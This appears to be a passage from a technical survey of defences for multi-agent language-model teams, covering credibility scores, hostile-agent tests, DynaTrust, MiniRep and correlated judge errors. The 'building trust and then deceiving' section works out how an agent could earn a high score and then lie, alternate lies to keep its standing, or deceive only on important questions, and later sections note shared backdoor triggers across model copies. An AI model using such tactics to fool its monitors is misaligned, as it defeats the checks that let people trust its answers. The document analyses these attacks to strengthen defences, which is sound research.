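The paper's worked examples do not quite follow this formula. After a team of five gave one wrong answer, credibility scores rose by about 2% for agents with no share of the blame, fell by about 2% for those with 40%, and stayed the same for one with 20%. These changes fit a version of the formula that first subtracts an equal share of 0.2 from each agent's contribution and uses a learning rate of about 0.1.

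If the agents do not communicate, the system can calculate each agent's contribution with the Shapley value instead of having the judge divide the credit. The Shapley value averages how much the reward changes when an agent's answer is added to each possible group of the others. This requires evaluating 32 groups for five agents and more than a million for twenty.

Credibility scores are the language-model method most similar to error-driven weights, because the system keeps updating them from a measured error. But the error comes from an outside judge, so an attacker cannot gain weight merely by copying a victim's estimate, as it can with distance-based weights.

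### Teams with a hostile majority

In the main tests, five agents exchanged messages over six randomly chosen links, and three of them had instructions to introduce subtle errors. A coordinator then combined the agents' answers. The table shows the accuracy with and without credibility scores.

| Agents' model | School maths, without → with | Multiple-choice maths and statistics, without → with |
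|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 39.5% → 47.5% | 20.5% → 35.5% |
| Mistral (7B) | 6% → 12% | 12% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 65% → 75.5% | 17.5% → 43% |

The scores helped in every case, but a simple majority vote did better than the scores on school maths, even though voting should fail when most agents are hostile. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that the hostile agents sometimes switched to the right answer during the discussion, so a hostile majority did not always produce a majority of wrong answers.

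On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy stayed near 31% whether one or four of the five agents were hostile, while naive methods never exceeded 24%. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so 31% is only about six percentage points above chance.

The method can tolerate a hostile majority because the judge is outside the team, just as a server with trusted data can tolerate a majority of hostile nodes. But it fails when the judge makes poor assessments. Replacing GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 as the judge cut Qwen2.5's accuracy on school maths by 54%. On programming tasks, even GPT-4o mini often accepted faulty code, and the team got 12% to 16% right, compared with 32% for a single agent before any discussion. Ebrahimi and colleagues note that a much stronger judge might be better used to do the task itself.

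### Building trust and then deceiving

A credibility score is based on past answers, but the system applies it to the next one, so an agent can answer well until its score is high and then start lying. Diffusion has the same lag when it uses running averages of past losses.

If each good answer raises an agent's score by 2% and each lie caught lowers it by 2%, as in the worked examples, the agent can double its score from 0.5 to 1.0 in about 35 questions. It can then lie about 34 times before its score is back to 0.5, even if the judge catches every lie. An agent that alternates between good answers and lies loses only 0.04% per pair, so it can keep its score almost indefinitely. It could also behave well on easy questions and lie on important ones, because the formula treats all questions alike.

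A higher learning rate would lower a lying agent's score faster, but it would also let a single mistake by the judge ruin an honest agent's score. It is better to make score losses larger than gains, or to check each new answer before trusting the agent's record.

Ebrahimi and colleagues did not test this attack, since their hostile agents had instructions to mislead from the start. The researchers acknowledge that more sophisticated attackers might evade the scores. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) calls the attack "trust camouflage" and argues that combining message checks with long-term records would expose it. The argument relies on a test with short bursts of bad behaviour, which is weaker evidence than a test of an agent that first builds trust.

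*Remember and Reweight* (2026) has each agent judge a peer on a more specific record, namely how often that peer was right when it took a similar position in similar past debates. An attacker would then need a good record on the kind of question it plans to lie about, but if it had one, the other agents would treat its lie as reliable.

### Tests with agents that turn hostile

Two successors have tested agents that behave well at first. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, count an agent's safe and unsafe actions and set its trust to

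trust = safe / (safe + unsafe),

where each unsafe action counts many times over. The system isolates an agent whose trust falls below 0.3. Suppose that an unsafe action counts 20 times as much as a safe one, and that the safe count starts at 1. An agent with 30 safe actions on record would be isolated after its fourth unsafe one. With 300 safe actions on record, it would take 36. The counts never fade, so a patient attacker can buy itself more time.

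Besides tracking trust, DynaTrust uses a small model to screen each instruction and send doubtful ones to a jury of trusted agents. In tests on programming teams where some agents behaved normally until a trigger appeared, it blocked more than 86% of the attacks. But the attacks followed a standard collection of harmful requests, which a screening model can recognise from their content more easily than a subtly wrong answer. The jury's votes also depend on each juror's trust and self-reported confidence, and a hidden attacker could raise both.

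*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the test that credibility scoring needs. Three of ten agents answered honestly for 30 tasks and then attacked during the remaining 70. In one version all three attacked every time, and in the other only a chosen subset did. The comparison included several rules that set weights only from past performance, but not Ebrahimi and colleagues' rule.

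MiniRep checks each new answer before using it. A small verifier model estimates whether the answer is correct, and the system also considers how well it agrees with the others and whether it looks manipulative. An agent's weight is its historical weight multiplied by

e^(3 × (quality − median quality) − 8 × risk),

with further penalties for flagged answers. A flagged answer loses almost all its weight, however good its author's record. Recent quality also falls faster after a bad answer than it rises after a good one.

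On programming tasks, MiniRep beat every other rule in five of eight tests of this attack, tied for best in two and lost one. The margins were small, with MiniRep solving 79% to 83% of tasks and the best alternative in each test solving 78% to 82%. The attack may have done little damage because the final choice depended heavily on the programs themselves. A program could earn 2 points for passing the examples in the task, but at most 1.25 from the weights of its author and of agents with matching programs.

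The maths tests are more informative because the software adds up the weights behind each answer. With a mixed team of strong and weak models, MiniRep beat all the alternatives under all 28 combinations of attack and hostile agents, eight of which used this attack. Part of that lead is unrelated to deception, since MiniRep was also ahead by 7.5 percentage points, averaged over all teams, without an attack.

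Two design choices favoured MiniRep. Zhang and colleagues trained its verifier and manipulation detector on several kinds of attack, including this one. The agents also did not read each other's answers, so a trusted attacker could not persuade the others. The results support checking agents' current answers as well as their past records, but they do not show how well credibility scoring itself would withstand the attack.

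### Judges that make the same mistakes

Suppose five judges each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058.

If five judges each err on 20% of questions, independently of one another, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time. If they always err together, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and the other four judges add nothing to the first. If they are all right or all wrong together on half of the questions and err independently on the rest, the majority is wrong 12.9% of the time.

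The last case is probably the most realistic. Acharya and colleagues measured whether two judges tended to be close to the reference rating on the same responses, and found a correlation of 0.45 to 0.53. By their formula, three such judges are worth about 1.5 independent ones.

Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

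Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing weak judges with strong ones may therefore make a panel less diverse.

More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reported similar results. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority did not always choose it.

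Shared mistakes weaken both designs. As in DecentLLMs, the geometric median cannot correct a mistake that most judges share, such as overrating long answers. RoPoLL's guarantee excludes this case by assuming that competent judges are right on average. Credibility scoring has a similar problem, because a judge that makes the same mistake as an agent will reward the mistake. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model to grade others. The grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company.

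### Copies of one model and the number of bad agents

Many guarantees assume that at most F agents are bad. For sensors, a designer can justify a small F if an attacker has to break into each one separately. Copies of a language model share the same weights, so a message that deceives one will probably deceive the others, and a hidden trigger planted during training is present in all of them. A single message or trigger can therefore make all the copies bad at once.

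One of the ten-agent teams in the MiniRep tests had three agents from each of two models and two from each of two others. A filter with F = 3 could cope if any one model failed, but not if two did. The designer has to estimate how many models might fail, and having only four models gives little basis for doing so.

Replacing a bad agent may not remove the fault. DynaTrust replaces an isolated agent with a fresh copy that has the same role but none of the old memory, which removes any false instruction stored there. But if the fault is in the model's weights and the copy runs on the same model, the copy has the same fault and starts with full trust.

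MiniRep limits how much copies can add. If m agents run on the same model, their combined weight can be at most

1 + 0.15(√m − 1)

times that of the heaviest one. Three equal copies therefore count as 1.11 agents, and a hundred count as 2.35. The cap also applies to honest copies, which is reasonable because their errors are not independent.

The system has to know which agents are copies. Zhang and colleagues argue that a registry could supply this information, but an attacker could register the same model under several names. Even honest labels may not be enough. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.
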